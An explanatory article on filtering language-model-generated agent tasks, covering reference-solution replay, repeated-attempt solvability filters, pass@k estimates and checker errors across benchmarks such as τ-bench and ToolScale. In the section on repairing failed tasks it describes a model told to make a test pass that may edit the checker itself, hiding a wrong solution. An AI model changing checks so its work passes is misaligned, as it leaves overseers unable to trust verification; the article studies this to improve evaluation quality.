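# Filtering LLM-generated agent tasks: broken reference solutions, unsolvable tasks and tasks that need no actions

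## What a generated task contains and how it can be defective

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts on a computer system by calling functions, such as one that looks up an order or one that issues a refund. Researchers train and test these agents on tasks, which are small jobs in a simulated shop, airline or office, each with an automatic check of whether the agent did the job. People wrote the early benchmarks, which are collections of tasks for testing, mostly by hand. Language models now write tasks in bulk, and many of them are defective. Some have a reference solution that fails to run, some are impossible with the information the agent has, and some let the agent pass without doing anything. Builders commonly run an automatic filter for each fault and keep the tasks that pass every filter.

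### Why models write the tasks

Writing agent tasks by hand is slow. For *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote an instruction for each task, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, reworded anything ambiguous, and repeated the process. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones that the agent rarely or never solved. In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that people need about two hours to write a task, or 208 hours for a benchmark of 104 tasks. Their generator produced 104 tasks in 1.8 hours, and a larger set of 1,040 for about $80 in model fees. The human figure is a rough estimate, but the generator would still be faster unless that figure were more than a hundred times too high.

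Training needs far more tasks than testing does. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple generated 458,752 training tasks across 64 simulated apps. At two hours per task, people would have needed more than 900,000 hours to write them.

Old benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the top for the test to separate them. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, as saturated. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on τ²-Bench, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on replacement tasks generated for the same three domains. Either harder tasks or broken ones would produce such a drop, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

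### The parts of a task

A task that uses a simulated database usually has the seven parts below, though builders give them different names. In the invented example, a customer wants to cancel a shop order.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Request | "I'm Dana Reyes. Cancel order 5117 and refund it to my Visa. How much will I get back?" |
| Initial state (the content of the database before the agent acts) | Order 5117: one desk lamp, $38.50, status "pending". Dana has a Visa and a Mastercard on file. |
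| Tools | `get_customer`, `get_order`, `cancel_order`, `refund_order` |
| Rules | Staff may cancel only pending orders. A refund may go to any card on file. |
| Golden calls (the reference sequence of tool calls, with arguments) | `cancel_order(5117)`, then `refund_order(5117, Visa)` |
| Information the agent must tell the user | 38.50 |
| Checker (the program or model that decides whether an attempt passed) | Compares databases and looks for "38.50" in the agent's messages |

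The agent sees only some of this. In τ-bench, the request goes to a second language model, which plays the customer, and the agent has to learn what the customer wants by talking to it. The agent can read the rules, but it cannot see the golden calls and can reach the database only through the tools.

The tools' code enforces some of a task's rules, while others exist only as text. In τ-bench, for example, a call that names a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. In its airline domain, baggage allowances depend on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. A reference solution can therefore break a written rule and still run without an error.

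Generators create the parts of a task in different orders. *ClawForge* (2026) fills in a scenario template, sets up the initial state, and gets its reference commands by carrying out the intended workflow in that state. Szot and colleagues have a model write the instruction, then the checker, then the database, and finally a program that solves the task. Keren and colleagues instead start with a plausible sequence of tool names, then ask a model to invent a customer, a story and database records that would make the sequence the right answer. When separate model calls write the parts, the parts may not be consistent with each other.

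Keren and colleagues count a task as valid if a program can check success and an agent can reach the target state from the request and the initial state. A slightly stricter definition is more useful for judging filters. It requires the task's request, initial state, rules and checker to agree, so that correct attempts pass and wrong ones fail. A checker can err by rejecting a correct attempt (a false negative) or accepting a wrong one (a false positive).

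### Scoring by final state

In most of these checkers, the scoring program loads two copies of the initial state. It runs the golden calls on one copy, and the resulting state becomes the target. The agent works on the other copy. When the agent stops, the program compares the two.

In the example, the target copy ends with order 5117 marked "cancelled" and a refund of $38.50 to the Visa. The agent may look the order up three times first, or chat about lamps. If its copy ends up the same, it passes the comparison. Yao and colleagues multiply this result by a second one:

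*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

Here *r*<sub>action</sub> is 1 if the databases match and 0 otherwise, and *r*<sub>output</sub> is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. An agent that refunds the right card but never mentions $38.50 scores 0.

The method is easy to run and needs no human judge. But it defines success by the golden calls, so if they contain a mistake, the checker measures every agent against that mistake. It also assumes that only one outcome is right. Yao and colleagues therefore put a lot of effort into rewording their requests, but some still allowed more than one outcome. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every τ-bench task by hand and found, among other problems, an airline booking for which the policy allowed either no checked bags or three free ones. The answer key accepted only the booking with no bags.

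An agent can also break the rules and still produce a matching database. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent may process a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which their policy requires, and still score 1. A matching database can also hide a bug in the tools. The *Tau2* documentation in Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of benchmark implementations, describes a tool in the original banking domain of τ²-Bench that is supposed to file a report about an interest discrepancy. The database had no table for such reports, so the call silently saved nothing. This did not lower scores, because the same code built both copies of the database and the report was missing from each. But an agent that never filed the report would have produced the same database, and only a separate check on the call could have caught the omission.

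Some builders add such checks. *τ²-Bench* (2025) has separate criteria for the database, what the agent told the user, required actions, and plain-language statements about the attempt. Others don't use the replay. Szot and colleagues use a Python function that inspects the starting and final databases. Li and colleagues add up weighted checks on a log of tool calls and on the agent's output, and a language model judge accounts for at most 55% of the weight.

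### Five ways to break the example

Suppose the generator writes the request and the golden calls but omits order 5117 from the database. The call `cancel_order(5117)` then returns an error. If the scoring program ignores the error, the target copy stays unchanged, and the database comparison favours an agent that changes nothing. *CrossEnv* (2026) guards against this by planning the initial data and the reference actions together and requiring every record that a call reads, updates or deletes to exist at the start or come from an earlier call. Dates in the past can also make a requested action impossible. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a curated version of the benchmark, leaves out tasks with this fault and several others, keeping 26 of the original 50.

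If the order is restored but the request is shortened to "refund it to my card", the task has a different defect, because Dana has two cards. The golden calls refund the Visa, but the request doesn't specify a card, and if the agent asks Dana, the simulated customer will make up an answer. A valid attempt that refunds the Mastercard therefore fails. This fault is common even in hand-written tasks. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions in τ-bench and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked a needed detail. One of their examples is a customer with two credit cards who asks to pay with "the credit card". A generator can easily leave out such details because it often has access to information that the agent lacks. In *E-Bench* (2026), the model that writes the tasks can inspect the whole database, while the agent sees only what its restricted tools return. The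 solver program of Szot and colleagues likewise has direct access to identifiers that the agent must look up.

The third fault occurs if the order's status is "shipped" instead of "pending" and `cancel_order` does not check the status. The golden calls then run without error but do the wrong thing. An agent that reads the rules and refuses gets a 0, while one that ignores them gets a 1, so the same task produces both false negatives and false positives. Cuadron and colleagues found real cases. In one retail task, the golden calls exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy required a different option. In an airline task, they issued a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy required the customer to have changed or cancelled the reservation first and the customer had done neither.

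A request can also be satisfied before the agent starts. If the generator stores order 5117 as already cancelled and refunded, the target state may be the same as the initial state, and the agent only has to state the amount. Szot and colleagues reject any task whose checker already passes on the untouched database, and *CrossEnv* omits records that the agent is supposed to create from the initial data. Some valid tasks, however, require no change to the database. In the corrected version of the certificate task, the agent should look up the customer and the reservation and issue nothing, so a do-nothing agent, one that makes no tool calls, passes the database comparison too.

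The last fault is a prompt that contains the answer. Suppose Dana only wants information and asks, "I paid $38.50 for order 5117. If I cancelled it, how much would I get back?" The agent can answer from the prompt without using the shop's system. Testing the task with an agent that does nothing would not expose the leak, because an agent that sends no message would fail. Finding the leak requires a no-tool screen, in which a model must answer from the prompt without tools. *E-Bench* makes it a design principle that an agent should be unable to solve a task without interacting with the environment.

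### ToolScale and its three rules

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., November 2025) describes ToolScale, a set of synthetic tasks from NVIDIA that combines the usual filters. NVIDIA built it as training data, not as a benchmark, for Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model that decides when to call other models and tools.

Generation starts from a domain such as railways or medicine. A language model writes a database schema, a list of subjects and the database entries, and a model checks each entry for agreement with the schema, for internal consistency and for plausibility. A model then proposes tools for the domain, and after that a range of things that people in the domain commonly want done. It turns each of these intents into a specific task, using the details of the database. The task consists of an instruction, the golden calls, and a short piece of information that the agent must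 mention along the way. Another model then makes the task harder, for instance by adding constraints or involving more entities. Su and colleagues remove the task if:

- running the golden calls reports an error;
- language models fail to solve it at pass@8;
- an agent can solve it without any actions.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes. The pass@8 rule presumably discards a task when all eight attempts fail.

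An attempt counts as a success if it meets three criteria. The database must match the one that the golden calls produce (execution correctness). The agent must have mentioned the required information (process fidelity). The attempt must have operated on the same database entries as the golden calls (operation completeness). The completeness requirement catches some attempts that final-state scoring would wrongly pass. For example, if order 5117 is already cancelled at the start, an agent that does nothing matches the target database but fails because it has not operated on the order.

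This makes the rule about tasks that need no actions harder to interpret. Under a strict reading of the criteria, an attempt with no calls could pass only if the golden calls operate on no entries. Su and colleagues may have used a looser test for this filter, but they do not describe one.

The paper's table of domains adds up to 4,063 tasks in 10 domains, from 247 in sport to 622 in medicine, each with 14 to 25 tools. NVIDIA's developer post *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* instead gives 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts for Orchestrator's training, and neither document explains the difference.

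Two other omissions matter more for judging the filter. The paper does not report, in its main text or appendices, how many tasks each rule removed or which models made the eight attempts. Without the removal counts, a reader cannot tell whether most of the generated tasks were sound or the filters removed most of them. The meaning of "cannot solve" is also unclear, because a task that a small model fails eight times may be easy for a large one.

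### Training use and evaluation use

The same filters apply to training and evaluation tasks because both have the same structure. An agent receives a request, acts on a database, and gets a verdict from the checker. A trainer uses the verdict as a reward, and an evaluator averages verdicts into a score. Li and colleagues offer one generator for both purposes. To build a benchmark, Keren and colleagues run the golden calls and then have an agent attempt the task with partial hints. To build training data, Szot and colleagues run a reference program and then give a strong model up to four attempts.

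These defects affect training differently. Orchestrator's training gives the model several attempts at each task and reinforces the behaviour of those that score above the group's average. If a task is impossible, every attempt scores 0 and none is above average, so the model learns nothing and the task mostly wastes computing time. ToolOrchestra in fact skips any group whose rewards are nearly identical (a standard deviation below 0.1). A task with wrong golden calls does more damage, because some attempts will match the mistake and training will reinforce it, so the model learns to cancel shipped orders. Free passes can mislead the model too, because the reward for a successful attempt in ToolOrchestra can also depend on cost and speed, which would favour the attempt that did the least work.

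Every defective task in a benchmark counts toward the published score. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that defects capped scores on the original τ-bench at roughly 70% for airline and 92% for retail. Their measurements suggest that the defects also changed the ranking of models by lowering some scores more than others. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last of three models with 45.3%, behind Qwen3-Thinking at 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, ahead of Claude at 72.1% and Qwen3 at 58.5%. These are averages over three runs of only 50 tasks, so the gaps of a few points on the original set may be noise. GPT-5's rise of more than 33 points, against 9 for Qwen3, is much harder to attribute to chance.

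## Running the reference solution to see whether it works

The simplest of ToolScale's three rules removes a task if its golden calls return an error. This doesn't require a language model. A program loads the initial state, makes the golden calls and checks the result. Builders call this replaying the solution. In a small simulated shop, a replay takes a fraction of a second and would reveal that order 5117 is missing. It can also catch other problems, depending on what the program checks after the calls have run.

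### The steps of a replay

The program starts by resetting the environment. If an earlier replay has already cancelled order 5117, the next `cancel_order(5117)` will fail even though the task is fine. The simulated date needs resetting too, because under a rule such as "customers may cancel within 24 hours", a cancellation allowed today may be refused tomorrow. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates training conversations for tool-using agents and fixes "now" to a single timestamp when it creates data for tasks that span several services.

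Next, the program checks each golden call against the tool definitions. The tool must exist, and the call must include every required argument with the right type. `refund_order(5117)` fails because it omits the card. The check also catches mistakes that a tool's own code may not report. For example, if the database stores order numbers as text and the golden call passes the number 5117, a loosely written lookup finds no match without raising an error.

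The program then runs the calls in order on one copy of the database, because later calls often depend on earlier ones. It sets a time limit, catches errors and records what each tool returns. After the last call, it checks which database records changed.

Finally, it resets everything and repeats the run. If a tool gives each refund a random number, two runs end in different states, and a checker that compares whole databases may reject a correct attempt. *CrossEnv* therefore requires a replay to have reproducible outcomes. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which generates simulated personal computers for training agents, applies the same idea to the initial state. It keeps a state only if two independent runs of the program that builds it give the same result. Two runs can still miss a rare fault. If a tool fails once in 20 runs, both runs would succeed about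 nine times in ten. Sun and colleagues make their checker less sensitive to random identifiers by comparing the contents of records and ignoring their IDs.

### Why a run without exceptions is not enough

Many tools for language models return errors as ordinary text instead of raising exceptions, so that the model can read the error and try something else. If `cancel_order(5117)` returns "Error: order not found", a replay program that only checks for exceptions will record a success.

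A lookup can also return nothing. Suppose the golden calls begin by searching for "Dana Reys", with her surname misspelled. The search returns an empty list, which is a normal result, and the remaining calls still work because the generator wrote the order number directly into them.

Some writes change nothing, as with the τ²-Bench banking tool that never saved its reports. The tools that Sun and colleagues generate carry a similar risk because every tool that changes data has a `confirm` argument, which lets an agent preview an action before committing to it. A golden call that leaves `confirm` off would presumably produce the preview, raise no error and leave the database unchanged.

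Comparing the database before and after the calls reveals writes like these, but it doesn't help with tasks that only ask for information. For tasks that change data, *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a pipeline for generating training examples, requires the replayed final state to match the one recorded when it first explored the environment. For tasks that only retrieve data, it compares the replay with answer evidence collected during that exploration. *ToolSpace* (2026) keeps a generated task only if re-running its calls passes checks on the final state, on intermediate snapshots and on fields that must appear in the tools' results. In Dana's task, a check on results would require 38.50 to appear in the output of some call. Without that check, the replay would test only the database half of the score, because the golden calls include no message to the customer.

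### Requiring the checker to fail first and pass afterwards

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), released in May, is a collection of 4,504 generated tasks in 1,040 domains, built mainly for training. Each task has a database, tools written as Python functions, a request, golden calls and a short checker function called `verify`.

In the simplest task of its day-spa family, Sarah asks for a Swedish massage with any available therapist who does massage, and tells the agent to choose one without asking her. The database has ten records, and there are three tools. The golden calls are:

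```
list_services()
list_therapists()
book_appointment("A1", "Sarah", "S1", "T1")
```

The arguments of the last call are an appointment number, the customer, the service and the therapist. The checker returns 1 if the database contains an appointment with the status "booked" for the target customer and service, and 0 otherwise.

Prime Intellect requires `verify` to return 0 on the initial database and 1 after the golden calls. The pseudocode below combines this test with the steps described earlier.

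```
def replay_check(task):
    start = fresh_copy(task.initial_state)
    if task.checker(start, start) == PASS:
        return "reject: already solved"

    end_states = []
    for run in (1, 2):
        db = fresh_copy(task.initial_state)
        for call in task.golden_calls:
            if not matches_tool_definition(call):
                return "reject: bad name or argument"
            result = execute(call, db, time_limit)
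            if is_error(result):      # exception or error text
                return "reject: call failed"
        if task.checker(start, db) != PASS:
            return "reject: golden calls do not pass"
        end_states.append(db)

    if end_states[0] != end_states[1]:
        return "reject: result not reproducible"
    return "keep"
```

If the generator had put a Swedish massage for Sarah in the initial database, the checker would pass before the golden calls ran, and the program would reject the task. If it had left out the target service, the checker would always return 0, and the golden calls could never pass. The test also catches many silent failures. The booking tool checks that the therapist is free and qualified, so if T1 did only manicures, no appointment would be made, and the checker would return 0 whether the tool had raised an exception or just returned a message explaining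 the problem.

A bad checker can still pass this test. Suppose `verify` looked for any appointment in Sarah's name and ignored the service. It would return 0 at the start and 1 after the golden calls, as required, but it would also accept an agent that booked her a facial. To catch this, a builder can run a solution that is deliberately slightly wrong and require the checker to reject it. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes such a test for command-line tasks, which it divides into segments. Each segment's checks must fail before the segment starts, and fail again after a version of the solution without its key step is run. The full solution must then pass every segment in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the system, with no network connection.

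Prime Intellect reasonably describes its test as a simple check of structural soundness. It then has a model attempt each task repeatedly, and keeps only the tasks whose pass rate falls within a target range.

### APIGen and the number of tasks removed

*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024), from Salesforce, was an early large-scale use of execution as a filter. It generated training data for function calling, in which a model answers one request with one or more calls. It used 3,673 working functions (3,539 web services and 134 Python functions). The examples had no simulated database or separate checker, so the golden calls were the answer a model would learn.

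Each example went through three stages. A format checker removed unparseable output and calls that used nonexistent functions or arguments. An execution checker ran the remaining calls and removed those that failed. A semantic checker, another language model, then read the request, the calls and their results, and judged whether they fitted together. Liu and colleagues instructed it to reject results that contained errors or showed that a call had failed, so they evidently expected some failed calls to get past the execution checker.

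They set a target of 40,000 examples for each of four generator models and reported these counts:

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 |

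The Mixtral-8x7B row adds up to 39,000, which is 1,000 short of the target, and the paper does not explain the gap. Execution failures were 39% of the target for DeepSeek-Coder and 8% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the strongest of the four models. All four are old now, and current generators probably write far fewer calls that fail to run.

The semantic stage gives a rough measure of how many flawed examples run without errors. Of the examples that ran successfully, it rejected 6% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, 21% for Mixtral-8x22B, and about a third for each of the other two generators. A language model made these judgments, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes. The stage also let some flawed examples through. Three people inspected 600 examples from the released data, which came from the two best generators, and found problems in 28, such as inaccurate argument values or unnecessary calls.

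Liu and colleagues also tested whether the filters helped by putting the rejected examples back into the training data. The trained models scored lower, and the smaller model's score dropped more. So the rejected data was harmful overall, though the sound examples in it may have been useful.

### "Executable" and "bug-free" in later pipelines

Sun and colleagues extended this kind of filter to tasks with a persistent database. Their pipeline chooses a sequence of tool calls and a set of matching records, and a coding model writes a script that logs in, makes the calls and tests the returned values. Once a script works, the pipeline stores it and reuses it for other records with the same sequence of calls. The pipeline removes any combination of calls and records that fails to reach the intended final state. Sun and colleagues conclude that this makes their dataset "100% executable and bug-free".

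The filter supports only the first part of that claim. It runs before the pipeline writes the customer's final request, so it cannot detect a request for something else. The paper does not report how many combinations the filter removed. It presents the exclusion of 4,299 samples, about 31.5% of the pool, as evidence that the pipeline eliminates execution failures, but the problems it lists in those samples are mostly things that agents did wrong in conversation. The most common were leaving out a required confirmation (30.5% of the problems) and making unnecessary tool calls (22.4%).

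For a measured rate, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, are more useful. They generated training tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, each with a checker written in Python. In their full pipeline, 94.5% of the generated checkers were executable. They then removed one component at a time:

| Pipeline | Executable checkers |
|---|---|
| Full | 94.5% |
| Without the rule-based validator | 86.2% |
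| Without the agent that repairs faults | 78.1% |
| Without the agent that reviews tasks and checkers | 62.3% |

The reviewing agent made the biggest difference to whether code runs, which is surprising because its job is to judge whether the request is clear and the checker's logic is sound. Its feedback may lead the generator to rewrite weak checkers from scratch, but the paper does not test this.

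A checker that runs can still give the wrong verdict. Lv and colleagues asked experts to inspect 160 attempts, ten from each of 16 application areas, and the experts agreed with the checkers on 82.5%. The remaining 17.5% is well above the 5.5% of checkers that did not run. The checkers rejected 17 of the 117 attempts that the experts judged successful, and accepted 11 of the 43, or about a quarter, that the experts judged unsuccessful. Results varied between areas. In the operating system area, the experts judged all ten attempts successful, but the checkers rejected four. Ten attempts per area are too few to rank the areas, however.

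### When the solution and the checker share a mistake

A replay tests whether the generator's solution agrees with the generator's checker. If both contain the same mistake, they agree and the task passes.

Dana asks for her refund on her Visa. Suppose the generator misreads the request, or takes the first card in her profile, and writes `refund_order(5117, Mastercard)`. The shop allows refunds to either card, so the call runs without an error. The target database now has $38.50 going to the Mastercard. Assume that each agent below also cancels the order and tells Dana the amount:

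| Agent's action | What Dana asked for? | Database comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no calls | No | Fails |
| Refunds the Mastercard | No | Passes |
| Refunds the Visa | Yes | Fails |

The first two rows are all that the two-sided test examines, and both come out as it requires. It never tries the third.

This kind of checker takes its target state from the golden calls, so replaying them can produce a different state only if the tools behave differently from one run to the next. Requiring the golden calls to pass is more informative when someone writes the checker separately, as with the `verify` function in the spa task. A separate checker that looked for a refund to the Visa would reject the golden calls and expose the mistake.

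How separate the checker is depends on what its author could see. *CrossEnv* runs the reference actions first and uses the results to specify what the checker should expect, so a mistake in the actions can carry over to the checker. *ToolSpace* also writes the request after the calls, based on them and the changes they made. That order would prevent the mistake in Dana's task, because a model describing a refund to the Mastercard would naturally write a request for one. The model could still write a vague request that leaves out the card.

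*Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes a checker from the task statement and the initial state, without access to a reference solution, official tests or correct labels. A checker made this way cannot copy an error from the golden calls, but it can still contain the same error, for example if two models misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. When the checker and the golden calls disagree, someone still has to work out which is wrong.

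A replay also uses information that the agent may not have. The golden call contains the number 5117 whether or not Dana mentions it. If she didn't, and no tool could find an order by customer name, the calls would still run without errors, but an agent could solve the task only by guessing.

### Other correct solutions

Replaying the reference solution tests one successful path and doesn't show how the checker treats the others. Sarah will accept any available massage therapist, so the spa checker correctly ignores which therapist is booked. A checker that required T1, the therapist booked in the reference solution, would also pass the replay, but it would reject every agent that booked the equally suitable T2.

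A harder task in the same family may have a real problem of this kind. Olivia asks for a facial, a massage and a manicure. Her request, as printed in Prime Intellect's post, gives a budget of $200, but the post's description of the task gives a limit of $195. The post doesn't show this task's checker. If the checker enforces $195, an agent that finds a suitable combination for $198 will fail despite doing what Olivia asked. A golden solution costing $190 would pass the replay under either limit.

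Builders can reduce the problem by checking outcomes and letting agents choose how to reach them. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which generates training tasks around recurring patterns of tool use, runs each reference solution to confirm that the task is feasible but does not require agents to repeat its sequence of calls. Sun and colleagues compare an agent's calls with the golden ones, but to make the comparison fairer, they allow independent calls in any order and drop golden lookups that only repeat information from earlier calls. Neither method shows that the checker accepts every correct outcome. A more direct test would be to write a second correct solution with a different outcome, such as a booking with T2, and replay it too.

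### Repairing or deleting tasks that fail

A replay can also remove good tasks. Liu and colleagues count a timeout as an execution failure, so they could discard a good example because a correct call went to a slow web service. They reduced this risk by first removing services that did not respond to test requests, but a service that works during testing can still fail later. They do not break down the execution failures by cause, so the number of good examples lost is unknown.

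Losses like this affect long tasks most, because every call can fail. Prime Intellect's golden solutions average 2.5 calls at the easiest level and 20.5 at the hardest. If each call had a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the task, a single replay would remove 2 or 3% of tasks of the shorter length and about 19% of the longer ones. The builder of a training set can generate more long tasks to replace those lost, but a benchmark with the same losses would unintentionally become easier.

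Retrying after a timeout takes little effort and fixes many of these failures. Others need a diagnosis. When a test of their generated tools fails, Sun and colleagues have a model decide whether the fault lies in the tool, the test or the data, then patch the relevant file and rerun the tests, up to five times by default. Diagnosis matters because a bug in `refund_order` would break every task that uses refunds. Deleting those tasks would leave the dataset with no refunds, while a single patch would fix them.

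The available figures suggest that repair rescues a large share of tasks. In tests by Lv and colleagues, the repairing agent accounted for 16 percentage points of the executable rate, and the whole pipeline cost about a dollar per accepted task. Wang and colleagues test candidates with agents' attempts instead of golden calls, and send failures back to the generator with the evidence. The median task in their final set of 341 had been through two rounds of revision, so deleting every candidate at its first failure would have removed at least half of the set. Their tasks are long and complicated, and the generator read an average of 70 million tokens, or word fragments, for each one.

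Repair has a risk that deletion does not, because a model told to make a test pass may change the test. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to edit a task's files, including the solution, the instruction and the checker's own tests, until the reference solution passes the checker. Suppose Dana's checker correctly expects the Visa and the golden calls pay the Mastercard. Changing one word in either file makes the replay succeed, but if the model changes the checker, the solution still pays the wrong card and the replay can no longer detect the error. Model reviewers gave the finished tasks average scores between 4.65 and 4.82 out of 5 for solution correctness, but averages that high could still hide a few tasks damaged this way.

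Converting 5117 from a number to text, or restoring a missing order that the request clearly describes, carries little of this risk because it does not change the task's meaning. Changing a card, an amount or an expected result does change the meaning, so a builder who allows such repairs needs to compare the repaired task with the original request before replaying it.

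## Attempting each task several times to see whether it can be solved

A replay can succeed on a task that no agent could solve, because the golden calls may contain details the agent cannot find. To catch such tasks, builders have a language model, the reference solver, attempt every task several times. The solver gets the request, the rules and the tools, but not the golden calls. If every attempt at a task fails, the builder discards it.

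A single accepted attempt shows that an agent with only the request and the tools can reach an outcome that the checker accepts, which a replay cannot show. In some pipelines, it is also the only evidence that the checker can pass. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, generated command-line training tasks that each had tests but no reference solution, so a successful attempt was the first sign that the tests could pass.

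Failures are harder to interpret because the task may be impossible, the solver may be too weak, or the solver may have been unlucky. More attempts help only in the last case.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make *k* attempts and record whether any of them passed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, point out that this gives a noisy result. They make a larger number of attempts *n*, count the passes *c*, and calculate

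pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* would all be failures. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of *k* up to 100.

Suppose a solver makes ten attempts at Dana's task and one passes. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten attempts, and nine of them leave out the successful one, so pass@8 is 1 − 9/45, or 80%. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@8 directly from the observed pass rate is biased low. Here, the observed rate of 10% would give 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 57%. For a task with a true pass rate of 5%, applying this shortcut to eight attempts would give about 24% on average, while the true pass@8 is 34%.

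With exactly eight attempts, the pass@8 formula gives 1 if any attempt passed and 0 if none did, so a filter that requires a nonzero pass@8 only checks whether at least one attempt passed.

### How many hard tasks the filter removes

If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, the task survives the filter with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>:

| Pass rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 100 attempts |
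|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 63% |
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 87% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 99% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A filter that discards tasks the solver fails in all eight attempts removes two-thirds of the valid tasks that the solver passes 5% of the time. Allowing a hundred attempts keeps almost all of those, but still removes more than a third of the valid tasks with a 1% pass rate. Some valid tasks are even harder. Chen and colleagues show three hand-written programming problems, all with correct solutions, that one of their models solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With eight attempts, the model would solve the hardest one only about 4% of the time.

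By the same arithmetic, a run of failures proves little about whether a task can be solved. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight failures rule out only pass rates above 31%, sixteen rule out those above 17%, and a hundred rule out those above 3%.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports tests of a small model on 128 coding tasks. The model failed all eight runs on 83 of them. Modified versions of the agent then tried each of those 83 tasks eight more times and solved seven, passing 10 of 664 runs. The paper attributes these passes to chance rather than the modifications, since a task with a 10% pass rate has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved after 16 runs, but the model is so small that this is only weak evidence that they are broken.

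### When the checker accepts wrong attempts

Extra attempts keep more hard tasks, but they also keep more broken ones, because checkers sometimes accept wrong attempts. If the checker wrongly accepts a share *f* of the attempts at a broken task, the task survives *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This is the same formula as before, so the table's 2% row also applies to a broken task with an *f* of 2%, which has a 15% chance of surviving eight attempts and an 87% chance of surviving a hundred.

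Consider an invented pool of 1,000 candidate tasks:

- 150 are broken, and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of attempts at them.
- 100 are valid but hard, with a pass rate of 5%.
- 750 are valid and ordinary, with a pass rate of 50%.

On average, the filter would have these effects:

| Attempts per task | Broken tasks removed | Hard tasks removed | Ordinary tasks removed | Broken share of the tasks kept |
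|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 66 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 16 | 109 | 44 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 13.3% |

With eight attempts, the filter removes about 197 tasks and cuts the share of broken tasks from 15% to under 3%. But a third of the removed tasks are hard but valid, and only 34 of the 100 hard tasks remain. With a hundred attempts, the filter keeps nearly all the hard tasks but also about 130 of the broken ones, so it removes almost nothing.

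A builder who records how many attempts pass on each task can do better. After eight attempts, about 72 tasks in this pool would have exactly one pass, and about 21 of those would be broken. Only about 22 broken tasks survive in total, so someone who read those 72 tasks carefully could find nearly all the broken ones.

A rare pass is suspicious even when the task is valid. Suppose the solver is right in a share *α* of its attempts and the checker accepts a share *ε* of the wrong ones. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the chance that an accepted attempt is wrong as

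(1 − *α*)*ε* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*ε*)

With *ε* at 2%, this chance is 2% for a solver that is right half the time, 28% for one that is right 5% of the time, and 66% for one that is right 1% of the time.

Rao and colleagues also tested the prediction on mathematics training data by having people re-mark answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Of these answers, 28% were wrong when it took at most two attempts to get one accepted, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. When two language models re-marked answers, the share marked wrong also rose with the number of attempts, but it was only 24% and 13% for five to eight attempts, so a model judge may miss many false passes. These rates may not carry over to agent tasks, because Rao and colleagues are partly concerned with correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which would be harmless in a task that only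 requires the right refund.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern for programming problems with human-written tests. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and false passes were more likely on the harder ones that remained.

### Changing the assumptions

The pool example uses one value of *f* for every broken task, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose instead that 120 of the 150 broken tasks can never pass and the checker wrongly accepts 10% of attempts at the other 30, so the average *f* is still 2%. Eight attempts then leave 17 broken tasks and a hundred leave 30, so after a hundred attempts the broken share of the kept tasks is 3.4% instead of 13.3%. If none of the broken tasks can pass, a hundred attempts remove all 150 and lose only about one hard task, so the only drawback of making more attempts is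 the extra compute.

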